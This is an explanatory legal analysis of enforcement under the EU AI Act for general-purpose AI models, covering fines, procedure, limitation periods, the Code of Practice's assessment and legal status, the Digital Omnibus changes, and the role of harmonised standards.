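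For a provider with a turnover of EUR 200 million, the maximum fine is therefore 7.5% of turnover. For a start-up with a turnover of EUR 5 million, the maximum is three times turnover, although the Commission must keep the actual fine proportionate. The General Data Protection Regulation sets a maximum of 4% of turnover, and the Digital Services Act sets 6%.

The Commission can fine a provider on four grounds:

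- It infringed the relevant provisions of the Act.
- It failed to comply with a request for information, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.
- It failed to comply with a measure under Article 93.
- It failed to give the Commission access to the model for an evaluation.

The same ceiling applies to all four. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or EUR 7.5 million for withholding information or access, but Article 101 does not include this lower maximum.

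The term "relevant provisions" certainly covers Articles 53 and 55. Koivula and Koch consider it highly plausible that it also covers procedural duties, such as notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk. If they are right, the Commission could fine a company for failing to notify it, even if the company managed the model's risks perfectly.

The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted "intentionally or negligently". Deleting a bad test result before sending documents to the Office would be intentional. Sending the wrong figures because nobody checked them would be negligent. Under EU competition and data protection law, which use the same phrase, a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it knew it was breaking the law. A provider therefore cannot avoid a fine on the grounds that it had not read the Act.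 If it took every reasonable precaution and still made a mistake, the Commission can request measures but cannot fine it.

When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, it considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also consider any commitments the provider made under Article 93 or in a code of practice.

Article 101 also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which are usually daily fines that grow until a company complies. Uuk noted that neither the Act nor the draft regulation explained when the Commission may impose them or how large they can be, and the final regulation does not explain this either. This omission matters most when a provider refuses to hand over documents or give access to its model, since a very rich company might prefer a single fine to cooperation.

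### How a fining case proceeds

The Commission can gather information and evaluate a model before it opens proceedings, so it may have done much of the investigation by then. If it still intends to impose a fine, it sends the provider its preliminary findings.

The Commission then gives the provider at least 21 days to respond in writing. The draft set a minimum of 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The Commission can extend the deadline on a reasoned request, but it can ignore anything that arrives late. The response must not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes that only provide evidence.

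Providers have no right to an oral hearing. BSA had called for one, along with an independent hearing officer, because both are standard in competition cases. Its argument is reasonable, since a dispute about how a model behaves might be much easier to settle if engineers from both sides could question each other.

Once the provider has the preliminary findings, it can request access to the Commission's file. The provider itself receives the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. Its external lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, except for confidential and internal documents of the Commission and other authorities. They must not share what they read, even with the provider. The Commission can withhold particular documents in exceptional cases.

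This arrangement lets the defence test the evidence without giving the provider a competitor's secrets. It is less reassuring for a downstream provider that has complained about its supplier. The final regulation does not include Uuk's proposal to treat a complainant's identity as confidential by default.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case by a decision. If a downstream provider's complaint started the case, the Commission must first let that company give its views. The European Commission can later reopen the case, including when:

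- measures to reduce a systemic risk have not worked;
- the provider has broken its binding commitments;
- the Commission closed the case on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information;
- the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

The draft had allowed the Commission to reopen a case "at any time". CCIA Europe objected that providers would never know whether a case was really over, and the Commission removed the phrase. But the list still only gives examples, so the change may make little difference. Uuk had recommended that the Commission publish the results of its evaluations, but the regulation does not require it to.

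### Time limits and the courts

The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. If the infringement continues, the five years begin when it stops. A provider that has never published a summary of its training data therefore cannot wait for the period to run out.

Any action the Commission takes in its investigation, even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five-year period. But the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time when the case is before the Court of Justice. If a provider gives a misleading answer in March 2027, the Commission would normally have until March 2032 to fine it. If the Commission requests more documents in March 2031, the period restarts and runs until March 2036. Another request in 2035 would extend it only to March 2037 because of the ten-year limit.

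Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it. Steps to enforce payment restart that period, and the regulation sets no overall limit on how long collection can take.

A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, starting in the General Court. EU judges can only uphold or annul most Commission decisions, but they have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines under Article 101. This allows them to replace the Commission's assessment with their own and cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the Commission fined a provider EUR 40 million, for example, the judges could agree that the provider broke the law but reduce the fine to EUR 25 million because the breach was short. They could also raise it to EUR 60 million if the legal maximum allowed.

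## How does a code of practice become approved, and has this one been?

The Commission found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025 but never formally approved it, although Article 56 of the AI Act then allowed this. In July 2026 the EU's legislators abolished formal approval. Articles 53, 55 and 89 still refer to an "approved" code of practice, and a finding of adequacy very probably counts as approval under those articles.

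### The steps in Article 56

Article 56, which Osborne Clarke reproduces with the 2026 changes marked, provides for these steps:

1. The AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting. It may invite all providers of general-purpose AI models and the national authorities to take part. Civil society, industry, academics, downstream providers and independent experts may support the work.
2. The drafters write a code that covers at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It should state its objectives and contain commitments or measures for achieving them. Where appropriate, it should also include key performance indicators, meaning figures that track progress.
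3. The Commission assesses whether the code covers the duties, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result.
4. The AI Office may invite all providers to adhere to the code. Providers of models without systemic risk can limit themselves to the parts on Article 53.
5. Participants report regularly to the AI Office on what they have done and what came of it.
6. The Commission and the Board monitor whether participants achieve the code's objectives. The AI Office encourages revisions where appropriate, particularly as technical standards emerge.

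Most of the requirements for the code's content are not strict. The AI Office and the Board only have to "aim to ensure" that a code has clear objectives and suitable measures, so a code can be valid without performance indicators. Indicators and reporting commitments must also reflect differences in participants' size and capacity, which allows a start-up to report less than Google.

The steps can happen in a different order. Signing has no deadline, but in 2025 the European Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August, so the first companies had to decide before they knew whether the Code would be approved.

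### How the experts drafted the Code

The AI Office launched the process in July 2024 and appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. Article 56 did not require the Office to use independent experts. It could have let providers write the first draft, but they would then have been proposing how they should be supervised.

After a kick-off meeting on 30 September 2024, the experts chaired four working groups. They presented a first draft on 14 November and planned four drafting rounds by April 2025, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). According to the European Commission, the process ultimately included three rounds of consultation, with over 1,400 participants, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Participants came from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and the member states.

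Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code. The Commission published it on 10 July, more than two months late, as Agence Europe noted in *'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice' unveiled in extremis by European Commission*. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that some members of the European Parliament complained that the final draft had lost material at the last minute and that nobody had consulted them on it. The complaint is about fairness more than legality, because under Article 56 a code should take due account of all interested parties, but nobody has a right to comment on the final text.

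### The assessments of August 2025

The Commission and the Board had about three weeks to assess the Code. Both finished on 1 August 2025, the day before providers' duties began to apply. The Commission issued an opinion, and the Board published a separate assessment with the same conclusion.

The Commission concluded that the Code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The Commission considered the Code's objectives clear and pointed to practical tools such as the form for documenting a model and the appendices on types of risk. The Code has twelve commitments, ten of them in the safety and security chapter.

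The Commission reached its conclusion by comparing the Code with the Act duty by duty. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* lists some of the matches. The documentation commitments correspond to Annex XI, which specifies what a model's technical documentation must contain, and the commitments on incidents and cybersecurity correspond to Article 55(1)(c) and (d). This method can reveal a duty that the drafters forgot, but it is less suited to showing whether a measure works in practice, and in August 2025 there was no experience to judge that by.

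The Commission acknowledged that the Code has no formal performance indicators but considered its reporting commitments adequate for now, especially those on systemic risk. This position is defensible because Article 56 calls for indicators only "as appropriate", but the lack of indicators makes later monitoring harder. An indicator such as the share of serious incidents reported on time would let the AI Office compare companies and years, instead of having to judge each company's reports individually. The Office has even less information on the transparency and copyright chapters, since signatories mostly keep their documents until it asks for them.

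The Commission also stressed that signing the Code does not exempt providers from other EU law, particularly copyright law. A publisher can still sue a signatory for copying its books, even if the signatory has a good copyright policy.

Article 56 also lists the level of detail in the public training summary as a topic for codes of practice, but the Code leaves this to the separate template. A provider that follows all three chapters but publishes no summary therefore still breaches Article 53.

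### Did the Commission ever approve the Code?

The original Article 56(6), reproduced in *Article 56 Codes of practice*, set out two separate procedures. The AI Office and the Board had to assess whether a code covered the duties. The Commission could then "approve a code of practice and give it a general validity within the Union" by a binding implementing act, like the one on evaluations and fines.

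An implementing act would have needed the examination procedure, in which a committee of member-state representatives votes on the Commission's draft and can block it. The adequacy assessment needed no such vote. Because the assessment is an opinion, which has no binding force under the EU treaties, a novelists' association that considers the copyright chapter too weak probably could not get a court to annul it. The association might have been able to challenge an implementing act if it could show that the act affected it directly.

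The Commission does not appear to have adopted an implementing act approving the code. Its page on the AI Board lists the Board's assessment and the Commission's opinion, but no such act. The Commission handled its second code, on labelling AI-generated content, the same way. It and the Board found that code adequate on 9 July 2026, when the Commission still had the power to approve codes formally.

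Sources use different words for the August 2025 decision, but they are all referring to the adequacy assessment. In its press release *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Commission said that the member states and the Commission still had to "endorse" the Code, and it calls the result an "endorsement" on its page about the Code. The law firm Baker McKenzie went further in *General-purpose AI obligations* (2025), writing that the Commission had confirmed the Code's "formal approval".

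### What general validity would have meant

The AI Act never defined "general validity". EU data protection law uses the same phrase for codes of conduct that the Commission extends to the whole Union. For general-purpose AI models, this extension would have changed little, because the Commission already supervises every provider in every member state.

On a broader reading, approval would have made the Code binding on companies that had not signed it. Some European governments do this with collective wage agreements, extending them to employers who took no part in the negotiations. If the Commission could have done the same, Meta would have had to follow the Code despite refusing to sign it.

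This reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Act. Articles 53 and 55 let a provider that does not adhere to an approved code show "alternative adequate means of compliance", an option that would be pointless if approval made the code compulsory. The Act also has a separate way to bind all providers. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117*, the Commission could approve a code or, "alternatively", provide common rules if no adequate code was ready in time. If approval bound all providers, it would turn a voluntary code into common rules.

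Formal approval would probably have made the Code a firmer benchmark. Meta could still have used its own methods, but it would have had to justify them against a text the member states had voted for.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced Article 56(6). The new version took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

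| | Until 26 July 2026 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses a code | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission, taking utmost account of the Board's opinion |
| Who publishes the assessment | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission |
| Formal approval with general validity | Possible by implementing act | No longer possible |

The Board has lost some influence. In 2025 the law required the Board to make its own assessment, and a negative one would have prevented a joint finding that the Code was adequate. Now the Commission could find a code adequate against the Board's advice, although it would presumably have to give good reasons.

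In recital 41, the European Parliament and Council explained that formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and, in particular, create no presumption of conformity. They wanted to let the Commission set harmonised conditions only where there is a real need.

The new version also shows that the Commission assesses adequacy more narrowly for codes on general-purpose AI models than for codes on labelling AI-generated content. For labelling codes, it must assess whether adherence is "adequate to ensure compliance" with the relevant duties. For general-purpose AI models, Article 56(6) requires it to assess whether a code "covers" the duties in Articles 53 and 55. A code could cover every duty and still allow a provider to fulfil one of them badly.

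### Does "approved" now mean "adequate"?

The Omnibus left the word "approved" in Articles 53, 55 and 89. If "approved" meant only formally approved, no approved code would exist, and none ever could. OpenAI, which has signed the Code, could still rely on it to demonstrate compliance, because the sentence that allows this mentions only codes "within the meaning of Article 56". But the same paragraph would, oddly, also require OpenAI to show alternative adequate means of compliance, because it would not be adhering to an approved code.

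Before the Omnibus, Article 56(6) used "assess" for one procedure and "approve" for another. This was a reasonable argument for this reading, since lawyers usually assume that a legislature uses different words to mean different things. The argument is much weaker now that only the assessment is left. EU courts also avoid interpretations that deprive a provision of any practical effect.

Recital 41 supports the same conclusion, because under it providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate" under Article 56(6). The recital refers to Articles 53(4) and 54(2), but Article 54(2) concerns representatives of providers from outside the EU, so the legislators almost certainly meant Article 55(2). A recital cannot override an article, but it can help to interpret an unclear one, and the same legislators who removed formal approval wrote this recital.

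The Code is therefore approved in the only sense the word can still have. A small doubt will remain until the legislators replace "approved" with "assessed as adequate" in the three articles, or the Court of Justice rules on the matter. The new wording took effect six days before the Commission's enforcement powers did, so the Commission never had to enforce the Act under the old wording.

Even if a court took the strict view, signatories would probably lose little. A signatory could present the Code's measures as its alternative adequate means, and the Commission would struggle to justify rejecting measures it had already found adequate. The signatory would still have to prove that it had carried them out.

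### What happens when the Code changes

The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years. Counting from publication, the first review is due by July 2027, just before providers of older models have to comply with the Act. The Office may propose earlier updates in response to new technology, new risks or experience with enforcement, and it may set up a faster procedure for these updates.

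A revision does not automatically bind existing signatories. The European Commission will share the new text with them and invite them to sign it, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. The Commission lists 28 signatories plus xAI, and because each company decides for itself, some could accept a revised version while others keep to the old one.

Suppose a provider signed in July 2025 but refuses to sign a 2027 revision that adds stricter cybersecurity measures. It is still a signatory of the 2025 text, but that text may stop helping it, because the Commission must keep the Code under review and, as CADE notes, remains free to reassess it. If the Commission decided that only the revised version was adequate, the provider would have to demonstrate compliance by other means, like a company that had never signed. The Commission has not announced a transitional period for such cases, though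 one would be sensible.

The revised version would also need its own assessment, because the 2025 assessments cover only the 2025 text. Otherwise the AI Office and the signatories could agree on weaker commitments and still benefit from the earlier finding.

The AI Office can issue guidance on concepts in the Code without a new signature or a new assessment. This is convenient for small clarifications, but it would be a poor way to introduce a substantial new commitment, since signatories could object that they never agreed to it.

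### Common rules if a code fails

Under paragraph 9 of *Article 56*, the Commission may adopt common rules for implementing Articles 53 and 55 if a code "cannot be finalised" by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds it inadequate. The Commission would do this through an implementing act, with a vote by the member states' committee. Unlike the Code, common rules would bind every provider, including those that had refused to sign it.

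The Commission did not need the fallback in 2025, because it had an adequate code one day before the deadline. The Omnibus left Article 56(9) unchanged, but it is unclear whether the Commission could still use the fallback if, for example, it decided in 2028 that the Code was no longer adequate for newer models and the drafters could not agree on a new version. The deadline in the article seems to apply only to finishing a code, so a later finding of inadequacy would be enough. In recital 117, the deadline seems to apply both to finishing a code and to finding it inadequate, which would mean that the Commission lost the power in August 2025.

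The article's wording should prevail over the recital's, and it would be odd if the Commission had to keep monitoring a code but could not replace it once it had failed. A provider that disliked the common rules could still argue otherwise in court. The new rule on labelling codes avoids this problem because it sets no date and lets the Commission adopt common rules whenever it considers a code inadequate.

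## What does following the Code establish, and what does it leave unproven?

Following the Code is good evidence that a provider fulfils most of its duties under Articles 53 and 55, but it does not prove that the provider complies with the AI Act. Some duties fall outside the Code. Others leave so much to judgement that a provider could follow every step and still manage a risk badly.

### Signing, adhering and complying

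Signing the Code means that a company complies with the AI Act only if the company does what the Code requires and those actions are enough to fulfil the Act.

To sign, a provider emails the AI Office a form signed by someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. By signing, providers "signal their intent to adhere", according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Anyone can check the Commission's public list to see whether a company has signed. The list shows what the company intended when it signed, but it is not evidence of what the company has done since.

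Adherence is harder to establish because the Code requires conduct as well as documents. The AI Office would need to read the model documentation, the copyright policy, the Framework and the Model Reports, and check whether the company's practice matches them. For example, it would need to check whether the company's web crawlers obey the opt-outs that the company promised to respect in its copyright policy. Outsiders can rarely check this kind of thing because most of the documents are confidential. A company may also adhere to the Code for one model but not fully for the next.

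The European Commission wrote in its statement on the start of enforcement that most providers of the most advanced models "have signed and are implementing" the Code. It did not name the providers or claim that any of them had finished implementing the Code.

Compliance is a legal conclusion. The AI Office judges it on largely the same evidence as adherence, but has to compare that evidence with Articles 53 and 55 instead of the Code.

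A provider can also break the Code without breaking the law. If a signatory sends its Framework to the AI Office after eight business days, it has missed the Code's deadline of five, but Article 55 contains no such deadline. The European Commission says the Code does not create new obligations or extend existing ones. The delay could still make the Office look more closely at the company's risk management.

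The Code states in its objectives, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that "adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Adherence still counts as evidence, but other evidence can outweigh it. For example, completing every field of the Code's documentation form does not protect a signatory if the AI Office then finds that the evaluation results in it are wrong.

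*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) puts this more strongly, stating that the Code "cannot discharge a duty". This is true of signing the Code, but it understates the value of following it. A provider that completes the form accurately has probably also drawn up the documentation that Article 53 requires. Whether adherence should also create a presumption of compliance is a separate dispute.

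### What signatories gain

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers rely on the Code, so a signatory does not have to invent its own method and persuade the Commission that the method is suitable. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) calls adherence a "straightforward way of demonstrating compliance". The signatory still has to show that it used the Code's method.

The Commission has also promised to focus its enforcement on whether these providers adhere to the Code. This makes supervision more predictable, because companies know in advance which documents the AI Office will want and what they should contain. But the promise only sets priorities, and the Commission keeps all its powers over signatories. The Commission offered this benefit to "signatories" in its invitation to sign, but to providers that "adhere" in the guidelines. The guidelines' wording makes more sense, since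 a company that signs the Code and then ignores it deserves more scrutiny.

Providers that opt out of a chapter lose the benefits for the duties it covers. Those that sign are supposed to gain "increased trust" from the Commission and others because they are open about their measures, but it is hard to tell how much this trust helps them in practice.

The promise of good faith towards signatories that had not yet implemented everything was most valuable in the first year. The European Commission said it would not "reproach them for violating the AI Act" before 2 August 2026.

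In its separate FAQ on signing, the European Commission promises patience "immediately after signing" and gives no end date. A company that signs today might cite this promise, but the Commission justifies it by the Code's recent publication, and that argument was already weak by late 2026.

Commitments under the Code can also affect fines. Article 101(1) says the Commission must take into account commitments "made in relevant codes of practice" when it sets the amount. Under the guidelines, however, the Commission "may" treat commitments as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances, if the provider has implemented them in line with the Code.

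The Act takes precedence over the guidelines, so the Commission has to consider a signatory's commitments. The Commission does not have to reduce the fine, and neither text sets a percentage for a reduction. Suppose two signatories negligently fail to report similar incidents. The first has a working incident-tracking system, but an employee overlooked one message, while the second never set up a system. Only the first has a good case for a lower fine. Having signed could even count against the second company, because it shows that the company knew what a responsible provider was expected to do.

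### Which duties the Code covers

The Code covers seven of the eight duties in Articles 53(1) and 55(1). It does not cover the public summary of training content, or several duties elsewhere in Chapter V:

| Duty | Part of the Code that covers it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Transparency chapter |
| Information for downstream providers, Article 53(1)(b) | Transparency chapter |
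| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Copyright chapter |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | None (the Commission's template applies) |
| Cooperation with the authorities, Article 53(3) | None, apart from a recital in the safety and security chapter |
| Authorised representative in the EU, Article 54 | None |
| Model evaluation, Article 55(1)(a) | Safety and security chapter, mainly Commitment 3 |
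| Assessing and mitigating systemic risks, Article 55(1)(b) | Safety and security chapter, mainly Commitments 1 to 5 |
| Tracking and reporting serious incidents, Article 55(1)(c) | Safety and security chapter, Commitment 9 |
| Cybersecurity, Article 55(1)(d) | Safety and security chapter, Commitment 6, with an exemption for some models |

The duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, in Article 52, is also outside the Code.

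An American signatory with excellent documentation still breaches the Act if Article 54 requires it to appoint an authorised representative in the EU and it has not done so. Even if a future code covered representatives, providers could not rely on it to demonstrate compliance with this duty, because Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let them rely on codes only for the obligations in Articles 53(1) and 55(1). Downstream providers can complain to the AI Office about a missing representative, because the European Commission's complaints channel also covers Article 54.

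The Code also leaves gaps in the duties it does cover. Article 53(1)(a) entitles national authorities to a provider's documentation, but the transparency chapter routes their requests through the AI Office. A voluntary code cannot take away a power the Act gives an authority, although the law firm Bristows, in *EU AI Act* (2025), reads the chapter to mean that national authorities cannot demand information from signatories directly. If a Dutch authority wrote to a signatory directly and the company refused to answer, it might adhere to the Code and still breach Article 53.

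Bristows also points out that the documentation form recommends word counts for many of its fields, none above 400 words. This keeps the paperwork manageable, but the Office may well want more detail, which it can request under Article 91.

Signatories do not have to apply the Code's cybersecurity commitment to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. However, Article 55 of the Act has no such exemption, and an attacker might also secretly alter a model that thousands of businesses use. A provider that left such a model unprotected could satisfy the Code, but it would struggle to show that its cybersecurity was "adequate" under the Act.

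### A signatory that publishes no training summary

Suppose a French company signs all three chapters and releases a new model in October 2026. It completes the documentation form, answers its customers' questions and follows its copyright policy. But it does not publish a summary of its training content, because it does not want competitors to know which websites it used.

The company adheres to the Code but breaches Article 53(1)(d). According to the European Commission's FAQ on the template for the summary, using the template is mandatory, and it is the "sole guidance" for this duty. The template has three sections:

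- general information about the provider, the model and the types of training content;
- a list of data sources, including the names of the provider's crawlers and the top 10% of all domains they scraped (for small and medium-sized companies, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower);
- relevant aspects of data processing, such as how the provider respected copyright and removed illegal content.

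The company is unlikely to succeed if it argues that its list of websites is a trade secret, because the Commission has already weighed trade secrets against transparency and set a different level of detail for each type of source. The company also cannot write a shorter summary in its own format.

This breach would be easy to discover, because the company must publish the summary on its website, and wherever else it distributes the model, by the day of release. If the company still refused to publish one, the Commission could fine it. The Commission would have to consider the company's commitments under the Code when setting the amount, but these concern other duties, so they are a poor reason for leniency.

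### Copyright and other laws

Following the copyright chapter helps a provider show that it has a copyright policy, but does not show that the provider respected copyright. The chapter states that its measures "do not affect compliance" with EU copyright law.

Whether a provider complies with Article 53 and whether it infringes copyright are separate questions. If a software error makes a signatory's crawler ignore opt-outs on a newspaper's website for a week, the company may have infringed the newspaper's copyright even though its copyright policy satisfies Article 53. A company that trained a model only on texts it owns would infringe nobody's copyright, but it would still breach Article 53 if it had no such policy.

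National courts decide whether a provider has infringed copyright, and the Commission's opinion that the Code is adequate does not bind them. The newspaper never agreed to the Code, so it would be strange if a provider's signature took away its claim. If the provider kept good records, following the Code may still help it show in court what its crawlers did.

The rules on training summaries are written on the assumption that rightsholders will enforce their rights. In its explanatory notice on the template, the European Commission says that information about training content should help them exercise their right to an effective remedy. A publisher that finds its website listed in a provider's summary could use it to prepare a claim.

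Other EU laws also continue to apply. A data protection authority can investigate a signatory for training on personal data without a legal basis. The safety and security chapter, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, states that other EU laws complement it and leaves the rules on protecting whistleblowers intact. Following the Code also does not show that a provider's products comply with the AI Act's rules for AI systems. If OpenAI follows the Code for the models behind ChatGPT, it still has to meet the separate rules on labelling AI-generated content.

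### Commitments that need interpretation

The AI Office can easily check whether a signatory sent a report within five business days. But many other measures require something "appropriate" or "adequate", and the Office has to decide what those words mean before it can judge adherence.

Commitment 8, for example, requires providers of models with systemic risk to define who is responsible for managing those risks, give these people appropriate resources and promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission published a report on how to interpret the commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, on 28 October 2026, almost three months after enforcement began.

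The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, where "the need for clarification is greatest". This measure requires providers to allocate four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance) and to describe the allocation in their Frameworks. An organisation chart could show that a provider has assigned all four, but not whether it assigned them sensibly.

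The report interprets the measures using the normal methods of EU law. It looks at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related laws, and the purpose of each provision. It also considers proportionality and the principle that a provision should have a practical effect. It then compares the measures with best practices in other safety-critical industries and uses the results to set priorities for each measure, with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

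The AI Office cannot tell from the wording of Measure 8.2 alone whether a provider adheres to it. The measure requires appropriate staff, money, information and computing resources for the people who manage systemic risks, and what is appropriate depends on the provider. For example, giving the risk team 1% of computing resources might be plenty for a company with one model that changes little, but far too little for a company that releases a more capable model every two months.

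The checklist should make these judgements more consistent, but signatories did not agree to it when they signed. The safety and security chapter does require them to interpret it in line with AI Office guidance on the AI Act, but it is doubtful whether a research report counts as such guidance. So a provider that departs from the checklist has not necessarily broken its commitment, though it would be wise to write down its reasons. It would be unfair to call a provider negligent for reasonably interpreting Measure 8.1 differently before the report came out.

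### A signatory that accepts too much risk

The largest gap between adherence and compliance may be in Commitment 4, on deciding which systemic risks are acceptable. The Code sets no general limit, and under Measure 4.1 each signatory normally defines its own risk levels based on what its model can do. The levels must be measurable, and at least one must be a level the model has not yet reached. The signatory must explain how it uses the levels to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and add a safety margin for errors and later changes. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

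The analysis *GPAI Code of Practice* by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, criticises this approach for letting providers decide which systemic risks are acceptable. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that providers also have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks. They use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the AI Office cannot easily compare their results.

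Suppose a company tests its new model's hacking abilities on 100 simulated corporate networks. Its Framework treats the risk as unacceptable if the model can break into more than 50 of them without human help. The model breaks into 38, and the company adds a safety margin of 10 in case its testers did not bring out the model's full abilities. Because 48 is below the limit, the company releases the model with only light safeguards. It uses external evaluators, justifies its decision in the Model Report and submits everything on time.

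The company has followed the procedure and done the arithmetic correctly, but the limit of 50, which it chose itself, is too high. A model that can break into 38 out of 100 well-defended networks could already cause enormous damage.

On what seems the better reading, the company has not adhered to the Code either. Measure 4.1 requires the levels and the safety margin to be "appropriate", and the company must justify how they ensure that the risk is acceptable. The chapter adds that signatories should interpret all its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If the AI Office only checks whether the company completed each step, however, the company does adhere to the Code.

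The answer matters less for compliance, because Article 55 requires the company to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a well-documented decision to tolerate a serious risk does not mitigate it. The Commission could evaluate the model and, if the evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern, request stronger safeguards. It would not first have to prove that the company broke the Code.

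A fine would be harder to impose. The Commission would have to show that the company breached Article 55 intentionally or negligently. The company would reply that it had followed a code the Commission found adequate, and that the AI Office had received its Framework with the limit of 50 and never objected. The Office's silence is not approval, but the defence would be somewhat persuasive if experts disagreed about where the limit should be. It would be much weaker if the Office had warned the company that the limit was too high, or if the company's own staff had said so before the release.

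This makes it important for the AI Office to know why a company chose a particular limit. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers do not have to disclose such choices as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without dictating what companies choose. The criticism is a little too strong for signatories of the safety and security chapter, since they must justify their risk levels to the Office and keep track of key decisions. But the public sees at most a summary, so outside experts may never be able to point out that 50 networks is too many.

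## What weight do standards and codes carry elsewhere in EU law?

Harmonised standards carry more weight than codes, because a company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity. Following a code of conduct under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or the Digital Services Act only gives a company evidence in its favour.

### How a harmonised standard comes about

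The EU has relied on harmonised standards since 1985, when it adopted the "New Approach" to product law. The case note *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* explains that legislators set only the essential requirements for a product and leave the technical details to private standards bodies. For example, a law might require that a toy not choke a child, and a standard then specifies how hard a tester must pull on a teddy bear's eyes.

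Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission asks one or more of the three European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) for a standard. A committee of member states votes on the request, which specifies the legal requirements to cover and a deadline. The standards bodies can decline it.
2. Experts draft the standard. For AI, they work in JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. They come from industry, academia and civil society, and apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend meetings but do not draft.
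3. The national standards bodies comment and vote on the draft, and the European body publishes the finished standard.
4. The Commission assesses whether the standard reflects the law. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

The presumption of conformity starts only once the Commission has published the standard's reference. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the first standard supporting the AI Act, on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission had published its reference.

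Private bodies write the standards, so outsiders may find it hard to see who influenced them. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What the presumption does

According to the European Commission, the presumption "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities". Without a standard, a toy manufacturer must explain in its technical documentation why its own design is safe enough. If it follows a harmonised standard, it only has to show that the toy meets the standard, and an authority that disagrees must prove that the toy breaks the law.

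Suppose a teddy bear passes the standard's pull test, but parents report that its eyes come off after washing. The authority has several ways to challenge the manufacturer:

- It can show that the bears in the shops differ from the one that passed the test. They then do not meet the standard, so there is no presumption.
- It can show that the standard does not deal with washing. The presumption applies only to the requirements a standard covers, which is why an annex matches the standard's clauses to the law.
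- It can prove that the bear is dangerous even though it meets a standard that does cover washing. This rebuts the presumption.

If the standard itself is too weak, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to it. The Commission can then withdraw the reference or restrict it to part of the standard. Until it does, other manufacturers can keep relying on the standard.

Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a national authority that acts against an AI system must state whether shortcomings in a harmonised standard caused the non-compliance. Chapter V has no such procedure for general-purpose AI models, but the Commission could probably use the results of its own evaluation to rebut a presumption of conformity.

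Harmonised standards are voluntary. A manufacturer can choose another design and prove that it meets the law, but this usually takes more work and leaves more room for dispute.

### James Elliott and the status of standards

In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), an Irish builder bought crushed stone for a youth centre in Dublin. The floors and ceilings cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when exposed to air and moisture. The builder sued the supplier under Irish sales law, which required goods to be of merchantable quality. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether a harmonised standard for such stone, EN 13242:2002, affected the dispute.

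It was unclear whether EU judges could interpret the standard, because a private body had written it. The Court held that they could, because the standard forms part of EU law. The standard gave effect to an EU directive on construction products, and a product that met it benefited from the directive's presumption. The Commission had also requested the standard, supervised its development and published its reference.

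But the Court also held that the presumption did not settle the contract dispute. Its purpose is to let products circulate freely in the EU, and it does not oblige a national court to presume that goods are of merchantable quality. According to EU Law Radar's summary, national law alone governs whether the standard supplies an implied term of the contract. A supplier can therefore satisfy the authorities and still owe its customer damages. Even a full presumption for AI models would probably leave a newspaper free to sue for copyright infringement.

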